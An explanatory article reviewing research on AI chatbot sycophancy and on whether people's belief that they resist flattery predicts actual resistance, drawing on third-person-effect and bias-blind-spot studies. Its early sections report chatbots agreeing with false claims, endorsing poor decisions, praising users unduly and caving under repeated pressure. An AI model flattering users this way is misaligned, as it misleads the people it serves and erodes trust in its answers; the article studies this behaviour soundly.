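# Do people who believe they resist AI flattery actually resist it better?

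## What resisting flattery means and how it is measured

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts warrant. Many people assume that flattery and persuasion sway other people but not them. Psychologists have studied this assumption since the 1980s, first for the mass media and more recently for chatbots. How to protect users depends partly on whether they can tell how well they resist flattery. If they can, those who resist badly can ask for help and the rest can look after themselves. Otherwise, a person's confidence is no reason to leave them unprotected.

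Self-rated resistance is how hard a person says they are to persuade or flatter. Measured resistance is how little people's judgements or behaviour change when they are exposed to a message or a chatbot, compared with similar people who were not exposed. Only experiments can establish whether people who rate themselves as more resistant also measure as more resistant.

### What counts as sycophancy

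Agreement is sometimes appropriate. A chatbot should confirm a correct sum, and a user's taste in music needs no correction. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where the chatbot validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Applying this definition requires some idea of what the user ought to have heard, which is easy to determine for arithmetic but hard for a family quarrel.

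The behaviour takes three main forms. A chatbot may agree with a false claim, for example that the sun looks yellow from space. It may endorse an action, such as a user's decision to ignore a friend's messages for a month. Or it may praise the person, for example by telling someone who submits a mediocre poem that they have a rare gift. Experiments on advice about personal conflicts deal mainly with endorsing actions.

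Researchers have not studied these forms equally. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four papers covered open agreement on checkable claims. Only one covered implicit flattery of a user's abilities, such as feedback that applies a lower standard without saying so. The team also surveyed 106 experts. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed a good deal about which behaviours qualify. They reliably recognised open flattery and unwarranted praise, but not softened criticism that conveys the same deference. If experts disagree about softened criticism, a user's report that a chatbot did not flatter them is weak evidence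 that it did not.

The forms also affect people differently. In one experiment that Ye and colleagues review, validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. Someone might be unmoved by compliments but still become more extreme when given only facts that support their side.

Sycophancy differs from persuasion, which tries to move people towards a view they do not hold. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that sycophancy in chatbots is mostly reactive, meaning that the chatbot goes along with a stance or feeling the user has already revealed. Human flatterers more often take the initiative, for example by steering a conversation towards topics that invite a compliment.

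Experimenters can detect successful persuasion when people switch sides, but to detect successful sycophancy they have to check whether people have stayed on the same side and become more certain, more extreme or less willing to apologise. A user can truthfully say that the chatbot did not change their mind even when it has influenced them in one of these ways. Findings about resistance to persuasion therefore apply to flattery only by analogy, and may not hold for it.

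### Why chatbots flatter

The standard explanation for AI flattery starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers with a high predicted score. If raters like to hear that they are right, training rewards agreement whether or not the user is right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, scored the answers in 15,000 such comparisons on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although people also favoured truthful answers. A GPT-4o update described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) fits this explanation. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Some expert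 testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that human approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. After training on example conversations, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, larger commercial models that had gone through preference training themselves wrote a sizeable share of the example conversations, so human approval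 may have influenced the small models indirectly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large datasets in which people chose between answers. People chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of that margin came from cases where the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but slightly negative in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. People seem to reward unwarranted agreement in some settings and not in others, depending on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

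### How sycophantic current models are

Models current in the autumn of 2026 still often give in when a user keeps pressing. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 390 scenarios that tempt a model into sycophancy, each a conversation with five messages from a simulated user and five replies from the model. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of them, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 42.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Of the failures the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. These rates do not estimate how often ordinary users meet sycophancy, because the team wrote the scenarios to provoke it. The team also prepared two candidates for each place in the test, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one.

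Developers can lower these rates, but doing so can make other faults more common. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. In a separate set of scenarios, however, it ignored or distorted what users had said about their feelings in 41.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a milder version of this trade-off, with Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give discouraging or moralising replies.

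Measured rates of sycophancy vary by test and by model. Across 14 mostly older models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 0.18% to 47.88% of replies to a single message. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, counted how often 17 models reversed a firm opinion merely because the user preferred the opposite. The rates ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models reversed less. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports sycophancy scores for ten models given conflict scenarios. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

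Different tests of sycophancy do not produce a single ranking of models. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks that rank Gemini as the most and the least sycophantic model, because one tests whether a model abandons correct facts and the other tests how it handles personal advice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one benchmark, cites work showing that measured sycophancy also changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting a view.

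Most experiments on how people respond to sycophantic chatbots used older models such as GPT-4o. The effects they found may differ in size with a model that flatters less often or more subtly. These experiments can still help show whether people who rate themselves as resistant were swayed least, because that depends more on the people than on the model.

### Why nobody can observe one person's resistance

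Suppose Maria quarrels with her sister, talks it over with a chatbot and ends up 80% sure that she was in the right. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference between that 80% and how sure she would have been at the same moment if she had never opened the chatbot. We would need both numbers to know how well she resisted, but we can't observe the second because she did use it.

Asking Maria how sure she is before the conversation doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. If she was 70% sure before and 80% sure after, the increase may come from the chatbot or from spending an hour going over the quarrel, which might have hardened her view anyway. Asking her afterwards how much the chatbot moved her measures her perceived influence. Her answer is a guess, because she knows no better than anyone else how sure she would have been without the chatbot.

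Researchers can compare the same chatbot with and without pressure from the user because, unlike a person, it can start each conversation with no memory of the others. Jiang and colleagues asked each model a neutral question 30 times in fresh conversations and kept the topics on which it gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then sampled 30 more answers in new conversations where the user preferred the opposite verdict.

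Experimenters get around this problem by estimating the average effect of flattery across a group. They randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot or to a comparison condition, such as a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. Because assignment is random, the comparison group shows roughly what the flattered group would have thought without the flattery. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average effect, but not the effect on Maria herself.

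Records of ordinary chatbot use are a poor way to measure resistance, partly because some people receive more flattery than others. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages when the simulated author seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the author seemed open to it. Stubborn users may therefore receive more flattery than receptive ones, and comparing the two groups in daily life would confuse how much flattery each received with how well each resisted it.

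Researchers often compare results from studies that use different scales by reporting a standardised effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If flattered participants average 5.2 on a seven-point scale, the others average 4.8 and the typical spread is 1.0, the effect size is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An effect size of 0.4 could mean that flattery moved everyone a little, or that it moved a minority a lot and the rest not at all. People differ much in resistance only in the second case, so only then could their beliefs about their own resistance reveal much about who resists better.

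### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Finding out whether people overrate their resistance on average requires knowing both how resistant a group's members believe they are and how much flattery actually sways them. Two well-known findings seem relevant: the third-person effect, the tendency to think that messages influence other people more than oneself, and the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases more readily in others than in one's own judgement.

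*Do people who rate their own resistance higher resist better than those who rate it lower?* This question is about how people rank within the group. It matters when deciding whether to rely on someone's confidence, or whether to offer protection only to those who say they need it.

*Does changing the belief change the resistance?* People may know from experience that they are stubborn, so their self-ratings could be informative even if persuading someone that they are stubborn would not make them so. To test whether the belief itself has an effect, researchers can change it in a random half of participants, for instance with a warning or a lesson, and then expose everyone to the same flattery. The lesson may also teach a useful skill, so a careful design has to separate the effect of the skill from the effect of the belief.

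An invented example shows that answering one question does not answer the others. Four people each predict how many points, on a scale of 0 to 100, a flattering chatbot will add to their certainty that they were right in a quarrel. A low prediction means high self-rated resistance. Because the people are imaginary, we can know how much their certainty truly shifts.

| Person | Predicted shift | True shift, first example | True shift, second example |
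|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Chloe | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Dev | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 12.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 |

In the first example, all four people overrate their resistance by exactly ten points, but their predictions still rank them correctly. Ana expects to resist best and Dev expects to move most, and both are right. Someone who could warn only one of the four could use their predictions to choose Dev.

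In the second example, the average prediction is exactly right, so a researcher who looked only at survey averages would conclude that people judge their resistance well. But the correlation between predicted and true shifts is zero, so the predictions don't help identify who resists better. Ana still thinks she resists best, but she shifts three times as far as Ben. A warning sent to Dev, who expects the largest shift, would miss Chloe, who shifts twice as far as he does.

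Even if people overestimate their resistance, a person who says "I resist better than most" may therefore be right. And if people's self-ratings are accurate on average, that is no reason to trust a particular person's rating.

### The test for whether self-ratings predict resistance

With real people the true shifts are out of reach, but a randomised experiment can still show whether the effect is smaller among those who rate their resistance higher. The experimenter records self-ratings first, because flattery might alter them, then assigns exposure at random and fits this equation:

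outcome = a + b(exposure) + c(self-rating) + d(exposure × self-rating)

Exposure is 1 for people who met the flattering chatbot and 0 for the others. For an unexposed person the equation reduces to a + c(self-rating). For an exposed person it becomes a + b + (c + d)(self-rating). Subtracting the one from the other leaves the effect of the flattery:

effect = b + d(self-rating)

So b is the effect on someone whose self-rating is zero, and d is how much the effect changes with each additional point of self-rated resistance. (This d is a coefficient, not the effect size also called d.) If flattery pushes the outcome up, a negative d means that people who rate themselves as more resistant move less, a d of zero means that the rating doesn't predict who moves more, and a positive d means that people who rate themselves as more resistant move more. Statisticians call a trait or circumstance that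 makes an effect larger or smaller a moderator. The question about ranking is whether self-rated resistance is a moderator of flattery's effect, which is what d measures.

The coefficient c is easy to mistake for the answer. It captures differences between confident and unconfident people that exist without any chatbot. Take invented values of a = 50, b = 20, c = 3 and d = −3, with certainty of being right as the outcome:

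| Self-rated resistance | Certainty without flattery | Certainty with flattery | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| 5 | 65 | 70 | 5 |

Both groups finish at 70 after the flattery, but the group with the higher self-rating moved less than a third as far. A researcher needs the unexposed groups to see this, because looking only at people who had used the chatbot would suggest that self-ratings make no difference. Without the unexposed groups, a researcher could also find a difference in resistance where none exists. If confident people start out with lower scores, they will finish lower even when flattery moves everyone equally.

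Estimating d precisely requires a lot of data. When a researcher splits a sample into equal halves and compares the effect in each, the margin of error on that comparison is twice the margin on the overall effect, so equal precision requires four times as many participants. A study that finds no significant d may have been too small to detect one, so the range of values consistent with its data is more informative than whether the result was significant. Researchers can randomly assign participants to receive flattery, but not to feel resistant, and people who feel resistant may also be older, better educated or less interested in chatbots. A negative d would therefore show that people who feel resistant are swayed less, but not that their belief protects them.

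No published study appears to have first measured how well people think they resist chatbot flattery, then randomly assigned exposure to it and tested whether those beliefs predicted its effect. The available evidence comes from related cases, and the oldest evidence concerns the mass media.

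## Leaflets and media messages: do people know how much they are persuaded?

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison introduced the third-person effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). The idea came partly from an incident at Iwo Jima in the Second World War, when Japanese propagandists used leaflets to tell a unit of black American soldiers that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should surrender or desert. Davison knew of no sign that the leaflets had swayed anyone, but the Americans withdrew the unit the next day.

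Davison claimed that people generally think media messages affect others more than themselves. He also claimed that people sometimes act because they expect a message to sway others, whether or not it does. On this reading, the officers at Iwo Jima responded to how they thought the leaflets would affect their men.

Davison's own evidence was slight. He ran four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each. In one, people thought a campaign theme had influenced other New Yorkers' votes for governor more than their own. West German journalists had also told him that newspaper editorials had "little effect on people like you and me" but a good deal of effect on the ordinary reader, a claim he could find nothing to support.

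In *The Third Person Effect*, a blog post about Davison's paper, Monck quotes another example. In two surveys in 1945, the Opinion Research Corporation asked Americans whether the mass killing of Jews in Europe had changed their attitude to Jews in the United States. Nearly four in five said it had not. In one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or for worse. These answers could both be right. If one American in five did change, most people were right about themselves and right that some others had changed.

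Davison hypothesised that people overestimate the media's influence on others. He also asked whether they might instead underestimate its influence on themselves. Over the next two decades, researchers repeatedly found that people think the media influence others more than themselves, but few tested which of the two judgements was wrong.

### How large the gap is and when it reverses

By 1999, 45 published articles had tested the claim about perception, and all of them supported it. A year later Paul, Salwen and Dupagne pooled 121 effect sizes from 32 published and unpublished studies. The average was r = 0.50, where r is the correlation between whom people were rating (themselves or others) and how much influence they reported. The usual conversion gives a standardised effect size of about 1.15, which is very large. However, this is the difference between how much people believed the messages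 influenced themselves and how much they believed the messages influenced others. It doesn't measure how much the messages actually influenced anyone.

Paul and colleagues tested eight possible moderators, and three mattered. The gap was larger among students than among other people, larger in nonrandom samples, and varied with the kind of message. Students may show a larger gap because they think they are smarter than other people. The team also raised the possibility that the field had inflated its result by relying on students.

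Whether it is desirable to be influenced made no significant difference in that analysis, but Sun, Pan and Shen found it was the most important moderator in a later meta-analysis (2008). Individual experiments mostly support their finding. People report wide gaps for television violence and pornography, but the gap can shrink or reverse when being influenced reflects well on a person. In one study, undergraduates thought cigarette advertisements would influence others more than themselves, but announcements against smoking and drink-driving would influence themselves more.

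The gap also tends to grow as the other people become more remote. In a 1997 study, students who heard violent or misogynistic rap lyrics thought the songs would affect themselves least and young people in New York or Los Angeles more. Asking people to compare themselves with others does not seem to create the gap. When Price and Tewksbury asked one group only about themselves and another only about other people, they got much the same estimates as when they asked both questions together.

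Few people would be proud of falling for flattery. If Sun and colleagues are right about the effect of desirability, people should be especially ready to say that flattery works on others but not on them, whether or not that is true.

The evidence for Davison's claim about behaviour is more mixed. People who see a wider gap are more willing to restrict pornography, violent television, rap music and advertising for cigarettes, alcohol and gambling. The gap has not predicted support for restricting news or political content, including coverage of a famous murder trial and an advertisement denying the Holocaust. In *On the behavioral component of the third-person effect* (2008), the gap predicted responses to all three messages in a web survey, but the direction of the relationship depended on whether the presumed influence was desirable.

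Something else may explain part of these correlations. In the models in *Behind the third-person effect* (2001), the strongest predictor of support for censorship was a paternalistic attitude, the view that other people need protecting. Some researchers have since stopped comparing perceived influence on others with perceived influence on oneself. *When it affects me*, a paper on support for regulating health misinformation, describes a model in which people assume that others see the same content as they do and infer from this how much it influences those others. On that account, someone could favour restrictions without believing they are less gullible than the public.

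### Why the gap does not show who is mistaken

Suppose the students in a class read an article and rate its influence on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they give themselves a 2 and their classmates a 4. These averages can't both be right, because the students are one another's classmates, so the average effect on themselves and on their classmates must be the same. If the true average was 4, they underestimated the article's effect on themselves. If it was 2, they overestimated its effect on their classmates, and if it was 3, they did both.

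That argument fails when the two groups differ. If the students rate the general public instead, both averages could be correct, because students may be harder to persuade on that topic.

Which error people make also matters for policy. If they overestimate how much messages persuade others, some of the demand for restrictions is based on a mistake. If they underestimate how much messages persuade them, they may be right that others need protection but wrong to reject it for themselves.

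In 1991, Albert Gunther compared the actual effect of a negative newspaper article about an American police chief with people's estimates of its effect. He measured the actual effect as the difference in attitude, on a scale from −9 to +9, between participants who read the article and a control group who did not. He then asked people how much the article had changed, or would change, their own opinion and other people's. Their estimates for themselves were closer to the actual effect, so the main error seemed to be exaggerating the effect on others. A 1992 experiment by Gunther and Thorson on commercials and public service announcements suggested the same. But a 1988 study of defamatory news stories by Cohen and colleagues found that people's estimates for others were more accurate than their estimates for themselves.

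Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves*, identified a weakness in all three experiments. Participants rated their attitudes on one scale and the amount of change on another. A change rated "+2" does not necessarily equal two points on the attitude scale, so there is no good way to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. Participants also judged broad groups, such as other university students, whom the researchers had not sampled.

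### Comparing reported change with actual change

Douglas and Sutton used the same statements and seven-point scale throughout. After reading a message, participants rated how much they agreed with each statement now and how much they had agreed before reading. They then estimated both figures for the people around them. The difference between "now" and "before" is the change people reported, in themselves or in others. The actual change is the difference between participants' attitudes now and a baseline that the researchers measured without the message.

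In the first of three experiments, 80 psychology students at a New Zealand university rated six statements about gun control. A week later 65 of them read an extract from an American website that argued for the right to own guns. Their average attitude moved 0.45 points in favour of guns. They reported a change of only 0.07 in themselves but 0.33 in their classmates.

This experiment had no control group, so the week's delay or the first questionnaire could have caused some of the shift. The wording was also ambiguous, because students asked what they thought "before reading the material" may have pictured the minute before rather than the week before. In the second experiment, Douglas and Sutton therefore randomly assigned 87 psychology students either to read a message claiming that burning fossil fuels does no harm to the environment or to go straight to the questions. Those who read the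 message were 0.51 points more favourable to fossil fuels than the control group, but they reported a change of 0.18 points in themselves and 0.54 in their classmates.

The third experiment used a message that people might be glad to accept, an argument that fossil fuels cause damaging climate change. The participants were 92 friends and relatives of students. They reported some change in themselves (0.35), but again less than had occurred (0.57), although Douglas and Sutton had expected people to exaggerate their response to a worthy argument. Many participants were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for change.

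Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*, repeated the design with 96 students at a British university. Half read eight points suggesting that the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, was no accident, for example that witnesses had heard a bang before the crash. All of the students rated their agreement with five statements, such as that rogue members of the British secret service had killed her. Those who read the material agreed 0.93 points more than the control group, the largest effect in the series, but reported having changed by only 0.15 points.

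| Experiment | Actual change | Change reported in oneself | Change attributed to others | Underestimate of own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For gun ownership (2004) | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| For fossil fuels (2004) | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Against fossil fuels (2004) | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Diana conspiracy theories (2008) | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Douglas and Sutton concluded that people judge the change in others accurately and underestimate the change in themselves. All four experiments point in that direction, but some are stronger evidence than others. In the two on fossil fuels, the baseline came from different people, so it has a margin of error, which the significance tests ignored. Allowing for that error, the published averages and spreads are compatible with an underestimate of about −0.1 to 0.8 points for the message in favour of fossil fuels, and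 about −0.2 to 0.7 for the message against them. Both ranges include zero, so neither experiment on its own rules out that people reported their own change correctly. The gun-control experiment does not have this problem, because the same students supplied the baseline. The experiment on conspiracy theories does, but its underestimate is large enough to remain clearly above zero, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 1.1.

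The claim that people are right about others also needs qualification. In the gun-control experiment, students estimated their classmates' attitude at 3.75 in the first week and 3.79 after the message, a change of only 0.04. The estimated change was 0.33 only because, after the message, students put their classmates' earlier attitude at 3.46. Their first-week estimate was also wrong, since the class's actual average was 2.67. The experiment on the message in favour of fossil fuels gives clearer support, because readers' guesses about their classmates' earlier views matched the control group's guesses exactly.

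Gunther's results still disagree with Douglas and Sutton's. The better-matched scales are a reason to give more weight to Douglas and Sutton, but the same two researchers ran all four experiments, each with fewer than a hundred people, mostly students. The evidence favours the view that people underestimate how much media messages persuade them, but it doesn't establish that they do so for every kind of message.

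### Misremembering or denial?

An obvious objection is that participants may simply have misremembered their earlier attitudes. Someone who has forgotten what they used to think will report too little change without denying anything. In this design the two possibilities are tied together by arithmetic:

underestimate = actual change − reported change

= (now − baseline) − (now − recalled)

= recalled − baseline

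The current attitude cancels out, leaving the difference between the earlier attitude people recall and the baseline. In the experiment on conspiracy theories, readers recalled an earlier average of 2.53, while the control group averaged 1.75. The difference of 0.78 equals the underestimate in the table. The error in people's recall of their earlier attitude is therefore the same quantity as the underestimate, so finding that error adds no further evidence for the underestimate.

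The ratings cannot show whether people had lost track of their earlier view or knew it had changed and preferred not to say so. Writing down an opinion before reading and checking it afterwards could help people who lose track, but it would do less for those who are protecting their pride.

In the 2004 experiments, Douglas and Sutton also asked participants to rate directly how the message would influence them and others, which did not require them to reconstruct an earlier attitude. For the message in favour of fossil fuels, 4 on the scale meant no influence and lower numbers meant influence towards fossil fuels. Participants gave their classmates an average of 3.33 and themselves 4.02. On average, they claimed that the message had no effect on them, although its readers were half a point more favourable to fossil fuels than people who had not read it. People may still consult their memory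 to answer such a question, so this weakens the objection but does not rule it out. An average near 4 could also combine people who thought the message had pushed them towards fossil fuels with people who thought it had pushed them away.

The pattern of errors also counts against general forgetfulness. Students in the gun-control experiment recalled their own earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than they had been, but erred in the opposite direction when recalling their classmates' earlier attitudes. Forgetting the first questionnaire would not by itself produce opposite errors. Douglas and Sutton suggest that people assume their own views have been stable and revise the past to fit. Research on the bias blind spot further examines why people have so little access to changes in their own minds.

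### Do people who report less influence move less?

These results are all averages, so they bear on whether people overrate their resistance, but not on whether those who rate it higher resist better or whether changing the belief would change the resistance. Three of the four experiments took their baseline from other people, so they can't show how much any one reader's attitude changed. The gun-control experiment recorded each student's attitude before and after the message, and how much the student thought it had influenced them. Correlating that rating with the change in attitude would have roughly tested whether students who felt uninfluenced had changed less, but Douglas and Sutton do not report this correlation.

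Douglas and Sutton do report how well two measures of the same belief agreed. One was the difference between how much people said the message influenced them and how much they said it influenced others. The other was the same difference calculated from their ratings of past and present attitudes. Among students in the gun-control experiment, the correlation for classmates was −0.06, practically zero. It was 0.40 for the message in favour of fossil fuels and 0.05 for the message against them. Douglas and Sutton trust the 0.40 most, because in that experiment the wording was clearer and people were judging a group they knew. Even so, a person who looks unusually resistant on one measure may look ordinary on the other, which makes such ratings a poor basis for picking out who needs protection. Participants also gave the ratings after reading the message, so the ratings capture perceived influence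 rather than self-rated resistance.

### Surveys about chatbots and AI-generated content

In surveys about AI, people also tend to think better of themselves than of others. *I see a double-edged sword* (2025) reports a national survey of 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. Respondents expected to benefit from its positive influence more than others would, which is the reversed gap that researchers often find for desirable influence. They also thought they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people. This is closer to a claim of resistance, since using a chatbot critically includes not believing everything it produces.

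The wider the gap people saw between their own ability and other people's, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported teaching people to use it. In older studies of pornography and violent television, by contrast, people who saw others as more vulnerable tended to favour restrictions. One possible reason for the difference is that this survey asked about skill with a useful tool, and people who think others merely lack a skill they have may prefer teaching to regulation.

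The gap in perceived ability also varied with how much people felt they knew about ChatGPT, but not with how much they actually knew. If knowledge protects people, those who feel most superior to others may be no better protected. The survey could not test this because it measured beliefs, not a chatbot's effect on anyone's judgement.

Actual knowledge may matter more for persuasion itself. *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (2026), an article on AI-written health misinformation, suggests that understanding how AI works may matter more for the self-other gap than knowing about health. This proposal also concerns what people believe about themselves and others. To find out whether such beliefs are accurate, researchers would have to do with chatbots what Douglas and Sutton did with written messages.

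## The bias blind spot: are people who feel unbiased less biased?

In Douglas and Sutton's experiments, people underestimated how much a message had influenced them. Research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases more readily in other people's judgement than in one's own, may explain why. Several teams have also compared how unbiased people feel with how biased they are when tested, which researchers on media influence seldom did.

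### How people rate their own bias

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) first asked 24 Stanford students to read descriptions of eight biases, which the questionnaire called "effects" or "tendencies" to avoid sounding critical. One was the tendency to take credit for success but blame failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they showed each tendency, and how strongly the average American did, on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

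They may have been right, since students at a selective university could well reason better than the average American. So a year later, Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students on the same course to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller (an average of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates) and statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. But the students were rating one another, so the two averages can't both be right.

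The students rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings, either at the time or when they miss the deadline. Pronin and colleagues inferred that people exempt themselves mainly from biases they cannot observe in themselves.

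### Defending a judgement after hearing about the bias

In the second study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 of them rated themselves as better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this. After reading it, they predicted how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) expected a less flattering result than their own ratings. Another 63% thought their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

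Many of those who stood by their ratings may have been right. If half of the 91 students were better than average, up to 46 of the 79 could have been correct, and at least 14 of the 60 who stood by their ratings were wrong. Pronin and colleagues had no independent measure of the students' traits, so we can't tell which students were wrong, or whether the 19 who admitted bias had overrated themselves more than the other 60.

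The third study comes closer to flattery because half the participants received unearned praise. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, in which they matched photographs to self-descriptions. The experimenter then gave one student in each pair, chosen at random, a score at the 80th percentile and the other a score at the 30th. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than the other student did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the high scorers in these pairs rated its validity at 4.53 on average and the low scorers at 2.13.

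Everyone then read about people's tendency to trust tests they do well on. Students in those 15 pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). Nearly all of this gap came from the students who had received high scores, who rated the influence on themselves at 3.67 and on their disappointed partners at 5.00. They may have been partly right, because the low scorers' opinions were further from the middle of the scale. Without a group that received no score, we can't tell how much the praise raised one opinion and how much the disappointment lowered the other.

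### Looking inward for signs of bias

Suppose Tom interviews a candidate who went to his old school and rates her highly. Asked whether the school influenced him, he remembers weighing her answers and experience, and doesn't remember wanting to favour her, so he concludes that he was fair. But if the school did influence him, it did so by making her answers seem better than they were, and he would find no trace of that in his memory.

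When Tom's colleague Priya gives a high rating to someone from her old school, he can't examine her thoughts. He can only see what she did, and it looks like favouritism. He has judged the same conduct differently because he used different evidence for each person.

A second process makes the difference worse. As Pronin explains in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), people are convinced that they perceive the world as it is, a conviction psychologists call naive realism. They therefore assume that anyone who disagrees with them is missing something, and bias is a convenient explanation.

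Pronin and Kugler tested the first process in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). In one experiment, they asked people to judge bias in themselves or in others and explain how they did so. People judging themselves relied more on searching their own thoughts and motives for signs of bias, while those judging others relied more on how people generally behave.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, put the same questions to 404 Canadians and Americans and got a much weaker result. People said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection, both when judging others (4.80 against 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 7) and when judging themselves (4.67 against 4.38). The preference was slightly smaller when they judged themselves, as the explanation predicts. If Pronin and Kugler are right that introspection misses much of what goes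 on in the mind, people's reports of how they reached a judgement are weak evidence either way.

Another of Pronin and Kugler's experiments avoids that problem by changing how much people trust introspection. Students first read an article about how much of human behaviour is automatic. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes, these students no longer claimed to be less biased than others. This supports the explanation, but it concerns only what the students said about themselves, and they may have become humbler about their biases without becoming less biased.

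### The case for self-flattery

A simpler explanation is that people like to think well of themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross tried to separate this from the introspection explanation in a survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. Six psychology students had rated 16 biases on how aware people become of showing each one and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers claimed to be less prone than other travellers to the biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but not to the noticeable ones, which fits the introspection explanation.

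However, most of the biases that were hard to notice were also embarrassing. The more embarrassing a bias was, the more the travellers exempted themselves from it (r = 0.70). They exempted themselves less from more noticeable biases, as expected, but this correlation was weaker (r = −0.42) and fell just short of significance. Self-flattery therefore explains the travellers' answers at least as well as introspection does. Pronin and colleagues concluded that the two work together. In their account, people try to correct the failings they notice and excuse those that remain as common and forgivable, so the failings that still seem shameful tend to be ones they haven't noticed in themselves. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), Pronin, Gilovich and Ross likewise accept that the blind spot may serve self-flattery but deny that this fully explains it.

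Larger samples have since strengthened the case for self-flattery. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the first two studies in 2021 with students in Hong Kong and two groups of Americans. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The main result held up, with people rating themselves as much less biased than others (d = 1.00). But they also rated themselves lower than others on visible shortcomings such as procrastination (d = 0.34). The original survey, with 30 students, was probably too small to detect a gap of that size. Self-flattery seems a better explanation for this smaller gap, because people cannot easily overlook their own procrastination. Introspection can still help explain why the gap for biases is larger. Most people again defended their ratings after reading about the better-than-average effect. In the largest sample,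 only 109 of 621 Americans admitted that they might have been too generous to themselves.

### Giving each person a score

To find out whether people who feel less biased are less biased, researchers need a score for each person. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, asked 172 online workers to rate themselves and the average American on 27 items describing biases, from 1 to 7. They dropped items that duplicated others or correlated weakly with the rest, which left 14, including stereotyping and the tendency to do something because many others do. A person's score is the average of these 14 differences:

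blind-spot score = average of (rating of the average American − rating of oneself)

People who exempted themselves from one bias tended to exempt themselves from the others. When 83 of them answered again eight days later, their scores were similar (r = 0.80). The average score in another 661 people was 1.48.

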